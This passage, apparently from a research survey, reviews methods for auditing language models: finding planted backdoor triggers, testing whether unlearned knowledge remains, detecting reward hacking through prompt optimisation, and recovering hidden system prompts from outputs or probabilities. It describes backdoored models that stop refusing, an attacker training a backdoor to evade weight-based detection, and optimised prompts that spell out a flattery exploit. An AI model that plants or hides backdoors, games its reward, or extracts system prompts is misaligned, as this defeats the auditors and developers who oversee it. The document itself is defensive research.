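Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on the second stage of this attack, using four ciphers and two models. They started from the model that had already learned the cipher, trained a soft prompt on the 317 enciphered examples, and had the model state the soft prompt in plain language. For every combination of cipher and model, at least one of four runs returned a prompt that gave explicit harmful instructions or referred to harmful topics. When they started from a model that hadn't learned the cipher, all but one result were generic.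 SALVE therefore relied on the model's knowledge of the cipher to recover the meaning, though it never deciphered the examples one by one.

Some of these detections are less convincing than others. The prompts from Google's Gemma-4-31B were often statements about refusing harmful requests, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the model's safety training. Their classifier counted such statements as references to harmful topics, but some read like a standard safety policy, which a company might not find suspicious.

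### What a single prompt leaves out

Fine-tuning can change millions or billions of weights, while SALVE's final prompt has at most 256 tokens. Hu and colleagues expect such a prompt to show only a dataset's most noticeable effects, which may be why the search on steered data so often passed over drafts that named the animal. They suggest recovering several prompts, either by describing one soft prompt with a range of texts or by dividing the data into groups and recovering a prompt for each. All their datasets were made to contain a hidden effect, so they haven't yet shown how SALVE performs on ordinary training data.

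Another approach looks for the trait in the weights and doesn't need to express it as a prompt. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, assume that the auditor has several datasets for different tasks, all from the same teacher. They fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each dataset and record how the weights change. Changes that help with a task should vary from one dataset to another, while a hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. Their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

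S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets in each direction. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions that vary a lot and leaves the consistent ones.

To find out what the direction means, Egan and colleagues exaggerate it in the model and read what the model writes. In their tests, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in reply to unrelated questions. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and barely affected the tasks. This method needs more than one dataset, whereas SALVE needs only one. It always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so the auditor still has to judge whether the exaggerated behaviour is a trait or just a skill that all the tasks share.

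## Auditing a model for hidden triggers and deleted knowledge

SALVE starts from a training dataset, but an auditor often has only the finished model. They may suspect that it has a hidden behaviour, or that it retains knowledge its developer claims to have removed. With the weights, they can search for a prompt that brings out either. If the search succeeds, the model may have contained what the auditor was looking for, or the search may have built a prompt that would force the same output from almost any model.

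### The 2023 trojan-detection competition

A model has a backdoor when a trigger switches on behaviour that the model doesn't otherwise show. In 2023, the machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted a competition to recover such triggers. The organisers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights, to write 100 harmful strings, each in response to any of ten triggers. In one case, a sentence about investing part of one's income made the model write a terminal command that tampers with system files.

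Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that participants received each model's weights from before and after the fine-tuning, all 100 harmful strings, and the triggers for 20 of those strings. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 strings.

The organisers used two scores. One measured how closely the model's output matched the harmful string when it received a submitted trigger. The other, called recall, took each real trigger, found the most similar submission by BLEU, and averaged these similarities. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, compare several methods on the smaller model:

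| Method | Match with the harmful string | Recall of the real triggers |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, public version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | not given | 0.14 to 0.17 |

The winning team, Straznickas and colleagues, could make the model write every harmful string, but its recall was no better than the upper end of what random sentences score through accidental overlap. They report that no participant identified the intended triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this gap between eliciting the strings and finding the triggers casts doubt on using such methods for reliable audits.

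A better search would not have solved the problem, because other strings often made the harmful output more likely than the intended triggers did. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at a known intended trigger, it stayed there in only about a third of cases. In the rest, it moved to a nearby string that made the harmful output more likely. On models from an earlier phase of the competition, it stayed at the trigger in only 5.5% of cases. After that phase, the organisers trained the models to resist standard searches, which tied the harmful strings more closely to their triggers.

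This is consistent with the proof that the true prompt has the lowest loss, because the proof averages over all the responses the model might give under the true prompt, whereas the participants had to match one fixed string. If the real trigger gives that string a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.11. Another prompt that raises the probability to 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, so the search ranks it above the real trigger.

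The prompts that Straznickas and colleagues found may still have depended on the backdoors. When they searched for a trigger for one harmful string, starting from the known trigger for an unrelated string made the search much faster, and it sometimes succeeded within one to three steps. The fine-tuning seems to have somehow connected the triggers inside the model, although nobody managed to use this connection to find the intended triggers. Running the same searches on the original model would show how much of their success depended on the fine-tuning.

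### Prompts that work for other reasons

A prompt that produces the suspicious behaviour without being the intended trigger may still use the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) studies this in image classifiers and finds that alternative triggers are not rare. Suppose a backdoor makes a classifier label any image "dog". If a search changes a picture of a cat until the classifier labels it "dog", the changes may have activated the backdoor or added features that the classifier normally associates with dogs. Both produce the same label, so the label alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

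Language models offer even more ways to get a chosen result. *ContextBench* includes models that answer questions wrongly in response to hidden passwords. Its searches recovered some of the passwords but had trouble with those several tokens long. In a related test, the search sometimes raised its score by adding a second question that confused the model or by giving the model a different task. It also found a phrase about Japanese women that made the model give wrong answers for no apparent reason. An auditor who counted every such prompt as a trigger would report many that nobody had planted.

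### Triggers defined by meaning

The competition's triggers were particular strings. A hidden behaviour could also depend on what a prompt is about, such as a belief that nobody is monitoring the model. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B, assuming that the auditor knows the behaviour but not its trigger.

They didn't search for text. Their most successful method was:

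1. Collect ordinary prompts that don't contain the trigger, and write down the suspicious response.
2. Train a vector that, when added to the model's hidden states over the user's message, makes this response likely.
3. Build the vector from as few features as possible out of a fixed list. The list comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states down into many features, each with a short automatically generated label.
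4. Read the labels of the strongest features to guess the trigger.

A simpler method skips the training and ranks the features by how much a small increase in each would raise the probability of the response.

Qin and colleagues built three models with simple backdoors. The first refused to answer when the prompt mentioned fruit. The second's trigger was fruit and snow sports together, and the third's was astrology combined with prophetic language. The backdoors fired on 91% to 96% of prompts with the trigger and at most 1% of those without it. The method recovered all three triggers.

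For the astrology model, one researcher built the backdoor and another had to find the trigger knowing only the model's response. The search returned eight main features, whose labels included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also email and medical conditions. The second researcher then wrote prompts combining different features and checked which ones set off the response. Such prompts let an auditor test the guess in ordinary text, without the trained vector.

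The method failed in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies shouldn't eat bananas. They then tried to recover "peanut" from only the model's warnings about bananas. The trained vectors produced the warnings, but their main features had nothing to do with peanuts. Next, they searched for what would make an unmodified Llama model answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons. The vectors again produced the answer but didn't indicate Mars. The simpler method found a feature about Martian minerals at one of three layers, but ranked it among features about punishment, biblical characters and clothing.

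So a vector can produce the right response without using the model's normal route to it. Qin and colleagues also warn that their simple backdoors may have been unusually easy cases, since each had one fixed response related to the trigger. The fruit model's response contained the word "fruit", although the search still found fruit features when the researchers gave it only "I won't answer". They ended the project there but thought that better methods might work.

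### Testing hundreds of backdoored models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor can find a trigger under more realistic conditions. The auditor has the model's weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model, and can't be sure the model has a backdoor. The researchers trained about 800 backdoored models, based on six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The behaviours included answering requests the model should refuse, labelling unsafe messages as safe, and writing negatively about a subject. Some triggers were as simple as the token "pls", while others were a writing style or a topic.

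In a related post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues explain why the auditor has to know which behaviour to look for. An ordinary model already responds in specific ways to many phrases. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes it answer in Spanish. So a search for any phrase with a large effect would find many harmless ones.

Gradient search never recovered a planted trigger, but found prompts that overcame the model's refusals in general. Hughes and colleagues did better with a much simpler method. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, attached each candidate to about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the backdoor behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

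These figures show that the ranking can often be used to identify a trigger that is on the list, but a real auditor would have to build the list without knowing the trigger. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a given token only about 19% of the time. An auditor could test the whole vocabulary for a one-token trigger, but there are about 16 billion two-token phrases.

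Ranking first can also be very weak evidence that a candidate is the trigger. In one Qwen3-4B model trained to label unsafe messages as safe, 97% of the random candidates had the same effect as the trigger. In a Llama-3.1-8B model trained to stop refusing, the typical random candidate worked 53% of the time. In another Qwen model, 344 candidates worked better than the real trigger. The researchers also trained matching models without a backdoor, and in the clearest cases no candidate stood out in those. But their auditor doesn't have a clean model to use for this comparison.

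Hughes and colleagues note that a model on which so many random tokens work is suspicious in itself. An auditor might reasonably reject it without finding the trigger. However, this reasoning doesn't apply to a more carefully built backdoor that leaves the model's other behaviour intact.

They also propose a way to separate triggers from other prompts that work. Let B be a number that measures how strongly the model's hidden states indicate refusal, or another behaviour of interest. The method computes

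M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

where θ stands for some of the model's weights and x for the input. M measures how a small change to the input would alter B's dependence on those weights. Write σ(c) for the largest singular value of M when the prompt includes candidate c, and σ(∅) for its value without any candidate. The test is the ratio

ρ(c) = σ(c) / σ(∅)

The idea is that a planted trigger bypasses the weights that normally produce a refusal, which lowers the ratio. Other prompts may overcome the refusal while still using those weights, so their ratio stays higher.

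Most of the misleading candidates had ratios above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers had ratios below it. In the related post, a scan based on this idea recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG. But the cut-off needs testing on new models, since the paper defines it as 0.70 but uses 0.80 in its main comparison. The results for planted triggers are also averages over several kinds of backdoor, which can hide individual failures.

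Sometimes there is no single string to recover. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor with various phrases for Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", which were not in the training, also set it off in up to 97% of tests, and both names produced very low ratios. They seem to be alternative triggers for the same backdoor. An auditor who reported either name would have found the hidden behaviour and the general subject of the trigger.

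### Looking for the trigger in the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the original and looks for a token to which the changed weights respond unusually strongly, instead of searching for a prompt that works. On two small models, its top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger".

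This result depended on the controls. Any fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens more than others, and token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore used several clean fine-tuned models to work out how much the response to each token normally changes. The auditor needs those models and the original, which the auditor in *ToxScreen* doesn't have.

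An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar trained eight backdoored models to keep this signal low, the method missed the trigger in all of them, and the backdoors still worked every time. Even when the method finds the trigger, the signal is only a side effect of the backdoor. Resetting all the examined weights to their original values left the trigger working 97% of the time.

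Khilar also cites an earlier method that detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms, so some backdoors are detectable despite the poor results of gradient search. Researchers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable even with full access to the weights, but the proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly and may not apply to one who can only add examples to the training data.

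### Searching for deleted knowledge

Developers sometimes need to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous information from a model. Retraining without it is expensive, so they use approximate unlearning, which edits the existing model to behave as if it had never seen the information. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) reported that soft prompt searches can extract supposedly deleted information from these edited models.

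Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, asked whether eliciting an answer with soft prompts shows that the information was still in the model. They added a few soft vectors after an ordinary question and tuned them until the model gave a chosen answer. They reasoned that if unlearning had worked, producing the answer should take more soft vectors than it did before unlearning. Each search ran for up to 3,000 steps, and if it failed, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16.

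Their main test used TOFU, a set of questions about fictional writers. Models released before TOFU can't know anything about these people. Chen and colleagues took Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned them on the facts, and applied seven unlearning methods. They also kept the original models as a control. The table shows the average number of soft vectors needed:

| Version of the model | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
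|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the facts | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

The number of soft vectors needed to produce an answer was almost the same whether or not the model had ever seen the facts, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

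The search also succeeded on the control models, which had nothing to unlearn, so its success can't be evidence that all seven unlearning methods failed. Most of these methods do have known weaknesses, and simple rephrasing can get around them.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on *Who Is Harry Potter?*, a version of Llama-2 whose developers tried to remove its knowledge of the books. On average, the search needed 4.1 to 6.5 vectors, depending on the prompt format, and 5.6 for Llama-3, which hadn't been through this process. This comparison is weaker than the one using TOFU, which provides a model that definitely never knew the answers. Llama-3 had presumably learned about Harry Potter, and it differs from the altered Llama-2 in many other ways.

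One test measured how much text the search itself could supply by removing the question and using random characters as the target. One soft vector made the model write 150 chosen characters, and ten made it write more than 400. Some searches needed restarting, but none more than ten times. The characters came from a set of 94, which allows about 10²⁹⁶ possible strings of 150 characters, so the model can't have learned these particular ones.

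The information therefore came from the soft vectors. A random string of 150 such characters contains about 980 bits, and one vector in these models holds 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision, far more than the string needs. The auditor gives the search the exact text to produce, so the search can encode that text in the prompt for the model to output.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the trained vectors themselves differed between models with and without knowledge of the facts. A classifier could learn to separate the two groups in its training examples, but its results for the unlearned models were inconclusive. In an earlier version of the abstract, Chen and colleagues called such searches "an inadequate tool" for auditing. In the published version, they say more cautiously that the searches "can be" inadequate and need careful use.

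### The number of soft tokens as a distance

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses soft prompts to measure how easily a model can produce a behaviour. If one soft vector is enough, the behaviour is close to what the model already does. If it takes hundreds, the behaviour is distant. Nordby calls this the conditional distance:

C = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T

Here L(n) is the loss with a soft prompt of n vectors, and T is the loss that counts as success. When T has no obvious value, Nordby looks for saturation, the point at which adding vectors no longer lowers the loss meaningfully.

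Nordby trains one soft prompt on many examples of a task and measures its loss on held-out examples, whereas Chen and colleagues trained a new soft prompt for each answer and tested it on that same answer. This difference may explain why Nordby's result seems to conflict with theirs, in which the number of vectors could not be used to tell what knowledge the models had.

In one test on small Pythia models, Nordby found that soft prompts didn't improve predictions of ordinary text from the Pile, which the models had already learned to predict. The loss of the 410-million-weight model was 2.64 without a soft prompt and 2.66 with 1 to 64 vectors. Although a soft-prompt search can force a model to produce almost any single string, it evidently can't improve performance on new text at will.

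The distances also differed plausibly between tasks. Four vectors were enough to make every model repeat a single token almost perfectly. When predicting chess moves, a model with 160 million weights was still improving slightly at 1,024 vectors, but even the best version struggled to write legal moves. The soft prompt had probably taught it the format of chess notation and some common patterns without bringing out much ability to play.

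The count also depends on the quality of the search. On a grid pathfinding task, 64 vectors gave a higher loss than 16 in two of three models. Nordby suggests that the longer prompts hadn't finished training. Chen and colleagues needed fewer vectors when they allowed more steps. A distance therefore means little unless the auditor reports how long the search ran and whether more training would have changed the result.

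### Whether better tests can rule out the search

An auditor could limit the number of soft vectors, ask questions that the search hasn't seen, or compare the model with one that never had the information. Limiting the number of vectors is the weakest of these precautions, because a single vector could produce 150 random characters, which is longer than any text in TOFU. Even a limit of one vector therefore doesn't rule out that the search supplied the answer.

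Held-out questions are much more useful. Suppose a model is said to have forgotten 100 unrelated facts. The auditor could train one soft prompt on questions about 50 of them, then ask about the other 50. Training never used the answers to the second set, so it can't have stored them in the soft prompt. If the model answers correctly and the answers are hard to guess, they must have come from the model. The auditor has to split the questions by fact, because the soft prompt could contain the answer to a rephrased question about a fact used in training.

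An untrained control shows how many answers a soft prompt could get right by guessing or by learning the usual format. For example, a soft prompt might learn that most of the writers in a dataset have won a particular kind of prize. The auditor should tune a separate soft prompt on the control in the same way and compare the scores. If the unlearned model scores higher, that is evidence that it kept some of the facts.

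Chen and colleagues had the control but no held-out facts, while Nordby had held-out data but no model known to lack the ability in question. Using both a control and held-out data would answer the main objection to a positive result. A negative result would still be inconclusive, because facts could remain in the model in a form that this soft prompt doesn't bring out. A good control is also hard to obtain outside an experiment. The obvious way to make one is to retrain the model without the deleted information, which is what approximate unlearning is meant to avoid.

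Chen and colleagues suggest that hard prompts might work better for auditing because they are less powerful. A 20-token prompt for Llama-3 carries only about 340 bits, far fewer than one soft vector can. But a hard prompt can still contain a short answer or an explicit request for the behaviour.

### Searching only text that a user could type

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested this kind of search on models with a known hidden trigger. They built on inoculation prompting, in which developers fine-tune a model on examples of an undesired trait while a system prompt asks for that trait. The model tends to show the trait less without the prompt, but a user can bring the trait back by typing the prompt. Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with a new token and deleted the token before releasing the model, so that nobody could type it.

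They tested versions of Qwen, Gemma and OLMo with 27 to 32 billion weights, trained on reckless advice about extreme sports or personal finance. First, they tried 21 handwritten prompts, including the English description of the trait and imitations of the deleted token. On a danger scale from 0 to 1, none raised the answers' score more than 0.02 above the original model's. The most effective prompts raised the score by 0.17 to 0.51 in comparison models, which were trained on the same data with an English prompt.

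They then ran a gradient search that could return only text a user could type. The table shows the share of answers that contained dangerous advice a beginner might believe, using the most effective prompt for each model:

| Topic | Model | Original model | Trained with English prompt | Trained with deleted token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | Qwen | 15.0% | 21.5% | 4.0% |
| Sports | Gemma | 4.5% | 78.0% | 70.5% |
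| Sports | OLMo | 15.5% | 75.0% | 41.5% |
| Finance | Qwen | 3.5% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| Finance | Gemma | 11.0% | 60.5% | 52.5% |
| Finance | OLMo | 8.0% | 50.0% | 24.5% |

The search brought the trait back almost completely on Gemma and about halfway on OLMo, but it did not recover the hidden trigger. All 18 prompts it found, three for each row of the table, contained requests for wrong or misleading advice among unreadable fragments. None produced internal states like those the deleted token caused. The search found another way to bring out what the models had learned from the reckless examples.

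This conclusion needs the original models as a control. Under the same prompts, the original Gemma, which had not been trained on the reckless examples, gave sports answers with an average danger score of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the model trained with the deleted token. The trained model looked worse only when Africa and Holmes also asked whether a beginner would believe the advice, because the original model's dangerous answers were usually absurd.

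They designed this stricter measure after seeing the results of the gradient search, so it needs confirmation on other models. The measure also weakens their earlier result with handwritten prompts. In the sports test, a prompt describing a coach who dislikes safety rules raised Gemma's share of believable dangerous answers, by this measure, by 37 percentage points.

The Qwen results show the opposite risk, that an auditor might conclude a trait is gone when the fine-tuned weights still contain it. The search found almost nothing, but the trait returned when Africa and Holmes put the deleted token back.

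## Recovering prompts without gradients

Most of the methods so far need the model's weights, but many prompts people want to recover belong to commercial services, which keep their weights private. These services accept only text, so a searcher can't give them a soft prompt, and they return no gradients. If a service also hides token probabilities, the searcher can't measure the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a response under a candidate prompt.

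### The cost of estimating a gradient

Suppose that a service did accept soft vectors and reported the loss, but still returned no gradient. The searcher could estimate the gradient by finite differences, changing one number at a time and seeing how the loss responds:

∂L/∂zᵢ ≈ (L(z + εuᵢ) − L(z)) / ε

Here ε is a small amount and uᵢ is a vector with a 1 at position i and zeros elsewhere. A soft prompt of 20 vectors with 4,096 dimensions holds 81,920 numbers. One gradient estimate therefore takes 81,921 evaluations, one for each changed number and one for the unchanged prompt. Someone with the weights gets the whole gradient from one forward and one backward pass. Over 2,500 steps, the length of SALVE's soft prompt training, finite differences would take about 205 million evaluations.

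Changing all the numbers at once in a random direction gives an estimate of the gradient with only two evaluations. But in a space of 81,920 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the true gradient is typically about 0.0035, so a single estimate gives very little information about the gradient's direction.

### Searching on an open model

One alternative is to run the gradient search on an open model and try the resulting text on the closed one. Prompts sometimes transfer between models. Prompts that PEZ optimized on GPT-2 Large also helped larger models, and evil twins optimized on one Pythia model worked almost as well on a larger one as twins optimized on the larger model itself.

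In some cases the two models are the same. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers of Qwen and DeepSeek publish model weights and also run web services. If a service uses published weights, only its system prompt is hidden. A searcher can collect responses from the service and minimise the recovery objective on their own copy of the model, if it is the same version.

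With two different models, the true prompt may no longer have the lowest loss. Write q for the closed model's distribution under the hidden prompt and p for the open model's distribution. The search then minimises

KL( q(· | x) ‖ p(· | x, s) ), averaged over the queries x

The best s is the prompt that makes the open model imitate the closed one. It might include instructions about tone or length that the hidden prompt never contained, because the closed model writes that way by default. As a control, the searcher can run the same search on responses the closed model produces without the hidden prompt, if they are available, and see which instructions still appear.

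Transfer also depends on how the responses reveal the prompt. A search on an unrelated model could probably recover the rule about the digits 6 and 7, but not the animal behind subliminal data, because the link between the animal and the numbers seems specific to one model's weights.

### Searching a small space of soft prompts

Kharrat, Fourati and Canini (2024), in *ACING*, keep the soft prompt but give it to an open model, which writes instructions for the closed one. Their method repeats these steps:

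1. Choose a short vector a whose entries lie between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply it by a fixed random matrix P to get a full-sized soft prompt, z = Pa.
3. Give z to the open model Vicuna-13B along with a few examples of the task, and have it write an instruction.
4. Put the instruction in front of a set of test inputs, send them to the closed model, and average the scores of its answers.
5. Use that average to choose the next a.

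The search adjusts only *a*, which has far fewer numbers than *z*. Finite differences would still work badly, because a tiny change in *a* often leaves the instruction, and therefore the score, unchanged.

ACING gets around this with two kinds of small neural network. A critic learns to predict the score from a, and an actor learns to choose values of a with high predicted scores. The critic is a smooth function with known weights, so it can supply a gradient where the closed model can't. ACING trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions, which makes the actor less likely to favor values of a that one critic has overrated. It also rewards the actor for varying its choices, so that the search doesn't converge too early.

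Kharrat and colleagues allowed 165 instructions per task and mostly used ChatGPT as the closed model. Their instructions beat human-written ones on 76% of the tasks in their main comparison. For example, "Take a word and change it to its opposite" scored 0.82, while a person's more formal wording scored 0.70.

ACING looks for instructions that score well, which may not be the instructions someone used. When the task was to rate how similar two sentences are, the human instruction scored 0.00 and ACING's scored 0.21, but ACING's instruction nudged the model towards a rating in the middle of the scale. For rhymes, ACING raised the score from 0.61 to a perfect 1.00 with an instruction few people would use to ask for a rhyme, which begins "Input the word that the program thought I was inputting".

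To recover a hidden prompt, one could replace the task score with a measure of how closely the closed model's new responses match the observed ones. But Vicuna also receives examples of the task, so it might infer the instruction from them, with the soft prompt having little effect. Comparing the result with instructions that Vicuna generates from random values of *a* would show how much the search contributes.

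### Letting a language model propose prompts

In OPRO, a language model generates new prompts based on how earlier ones scored. The method needs no vectors and works with any system that can score a prompt. On the subliminal number data, none of its prompts named the animal.

A related method called GEPA worked much better on a different problem, detecting reward hacking, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning to earn a high score learns to exploit flaws in the scoring. Reward hacking is hard to detect because the learned strategy is stored in the weights. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) use GEPA to keep the weights fixed and have a language model rewrite the system prompt to raise the score. If the best strategy is an exploit, the prompt generally has to describe it.

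They tried this in three settings with deliberately flawed scoring. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the scoring rewarded the model for following the hint. In the second, the model earned a higher score by agreeing with the mistaken beliefs of users who had trusted its advice before. In the third, the model had to build a chain of words and criticise its own work, but admitting a flaw could lower its score.

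One optimised prompt for the second setting stated the whole strategy. It told the model to check how the user had handled earlier advice. If the user had consulted doctors or lawyers, the model should debunk their belief, and if the user had acted without checking, it should confirm it. In all three settings, most of the prompts that caused frequent reward hacking described the exploit. Models trained by reinforcement learning to hack at similar rates mentioned the exploit less consistently in their written reasoning.

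Biddulph and Carroll also provided GEPA with examples from a model already trained by reinforcement learning. This improved GEPA's prompts, even when the examples left out the model's reasoning. The task is close to prompt recovery because the prompts describe another model's behaviour as an instruction, although no hidden prompt had produced that behaviour.

The description can be incomplete. In two of the three settings, no prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning, so some of what the trained models learned may be hard to put into words. The prompt may also omit things the model already does by default. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often skipped the self-criticism before any optimisation, so the prompt didn't need to include that instruction. When the researchers removed the description of an exploit, phrases left in the prompt sometimes still caused some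 reward hacking.

This result probably differs from OPRO's result on the subliminal data mainly because the evidence is different. A language model can infer from a few conversations that the scoring favours flattery, but it can't infer from number sequences that their author loves owls.

A prompt that raises the score may contain little information about the data. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied methods in which a language model explains what was wrong with an answer and revises the prompt accordingly. Some researchers call this feedback a textual gradient. If it behaved like a gradient, training on wrong answers should make the prompt worse.

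Melcer and colleagues replaced the correct answers with wrong ones in training examples made up of science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. Accuracy didn't drop significantly on any of the three, though their tests could reliably detect only large drops. They suggest that the revised prompts mostly contain general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short. OPRO's prompts for the number data also consisted of general advice. Someone using such a method for recovery could repeat it with the queries and responses mismatched. Anything that appears in the prompt both times probably didn't come from the link between queries and responses.

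### Inverse models that read probabilities

The searches above start from scratch for every hidden prompt. An inverse model instead learns in advance from many known prompts and their outputs. It can then predict an unknown prompt from new output in a single attempt.

Morris and colleagues trained their prompt-recovery model on 2.33 million prompts for Llama-2. They started from T5-base, a small model that reads one text and writes another. For each prompt, they took the logarithms of Llama-2's probabilities for all 32,000 possible next tokens, split the list into 42 pieces, and converted each piece into a vector that T5 reads in place of a token embedding.

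The inverse model often got the form of a prompt right but the names wrong. It reconstructed a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* as a question about J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. It also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. For the base version of Llama-2, it exactly recovered 27% of held-out prompts from the training collection, but 10.5% of programming requests and 6.3% of prompts from a set of Anthropic conversations.

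Nazir and colleagues found that most of the 32,000 probabilities are redundant. Write h for the model's final hidden state, which has D numbers, and wᵢ for the vector that the model uses to score token i. The probability pᵢ is exp(wᵢ · h) divided by a sum over the whole vocabulary. Taking logarithms and subtracting the value for another token j cancels the sum:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Each difference is a linear equation in the hidden state h, so D differences are normally enough to determine it. Computing them takes only D + 1 probabilities, or 4,097 for the 7-billion-weight Llama-2. The searcher doesn't need to know the vectors wᵢ, because the inverse model can learn to use h in this transformed form. In practice, some of the equations are nearly duplicates, so the researchers used about 100 extra tokens.

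The smaller representation made it practical to use the probabilities from many steps of a response. This helps because some parts of the prompt may not come up until later in the response. On Llama-2 Chat, exact recovery rose from 24.3% with one step to 40.5% with 16. An inverse model trained on 32 steps reached 51.1% when given 64.

The method can still take many queries. If a service returns only text but lets users bias individual tokens, finding 4,097 probabilities to 16 bits of precision takes about 66,000 queries. That is far fewer than the 512,000 needed for the full vocabulary, but 32 steps would take about 2.1 million.

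Hidden system prompts, the main practical target, were much harder to recover. BLEU was 79.4 for ordinary prompts but 7.7 and 10.8 on two collections of system prompts. Nazir and colleagues attribute the gap to training that discourages models from revealing their system prompts.

### Inverse models that read text

A single text response contains much less information than a list of probabilities, but someone trying to recover a prompt can often collect many responses. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) use 64 responses to the same hidden prompt. Their method, output2prompt, also builds on T5-base. The encoder reads each response separately, so its computation grows linearly with the number of responses rather than quadratically. The decoder then uses all the encoded responses together to write the prompt.

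Training used 30,000 prompts and took four hours on one GPU. The method recovered 41.0% of prompts exactly from the base version of Llama-2 and 21.1% from the chat version. Raising the number of responses from 64 to 256 hardly helped.

To recover system prompts, Zhang and colleagues sent the model four ordinary requests, such as asking it to describe itself in 16 short sentences. An inverse model trained on GPT-3.5 produced prompts close in meaning to the originals for several other models, but rarely matched their wording. On 29 real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, the embeddings of the recovered and original prompts had an average similarity of 89.9 out of 100, while the BLEU score was 6.4. The inverse model also recovered almost no user prompts exactly on two collections it hadn't seen in training.

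Text-based inverse models can transfer better than those that read probabilities. Nazir and colleagues applied their probability-based inverse model for Llama-2 to Mistral 7B, where its token F1 was 37.7, compared with 61.0 for the text-based output2prompt. They suggest that their model learns to rely on details specific to one target.

No method of this kind can recover an instruction that never affects the responses. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that makes a model act as a historian until the user enters "CHANGE", and then as a futurist. Someone who doesn't know the keyword would recover only the part about history. The same problem makes output inversion unsuitable for finding an unknown trigger, unless some of the collected responses come from prompts that contain it.

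### Using the target model as part of the inverse

Ye and colleagues also recover prompts from text, but their method needs the target model's weights. They argue that a model that has learned to map prompts to responses already contains much of what it needs to map responses back to prompts. They train only an encoder, which turns one or more responses into a sequence of vectors that is in effect a soft prompt. The frozen target model reads these vectors in place of token embeddings and writes out the recovered prompt.

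In the first stage of training, the encoder learns to represent responses similarly if they come from the same prompt and differently if they come from different prompts. In the second stage, it learns from known pairs of responses and prompts, with the error measured on the text that the target model generates.

The method recovered 10.4% of hidden prompts exactly from one response each, after training on 15,000 prompts from each of eight collections. On the same test, output2prompt recovered 4.0%. For system prompts, the method used eight responses and recovered only 0.4% exactly, although GPT-4o rated most of the recovered prompts as close to the originals. The method needed about 20% to 30% as much training data as output2prompt to match its performance.

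The target's own weights may matter less than Ye and colleagues suggest. In a smaller test, exact recovery fell only from 6.65% to 6.55% when they used Qwen2 instead of Llama-2 to write out the prompts. If this holds more widely, most of the benefit comes from having a capable language model write the prompt, and little from reusing the target. An attacker could then use any good open model for that step.

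One justification for needing the weights is that some systems split a model's layers among several participants. But a participant in such a system also receives hidden states, which can reveal nearly every token of the prompt.

### Training an inverse model on the target's own text

*PTP*, the method of Suhail and colleagues, reads the target's text backwards to predict the previous token. It needs only one response to the hidden prompt and no access to the target's weights. Almost all its training data come from the target. The researchers start a text from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, and let the model continue for 256 tokens. Each training pass uses about 38 million tokens of new text. The researchers finish training with 400 real prompts and the target's responses to them.

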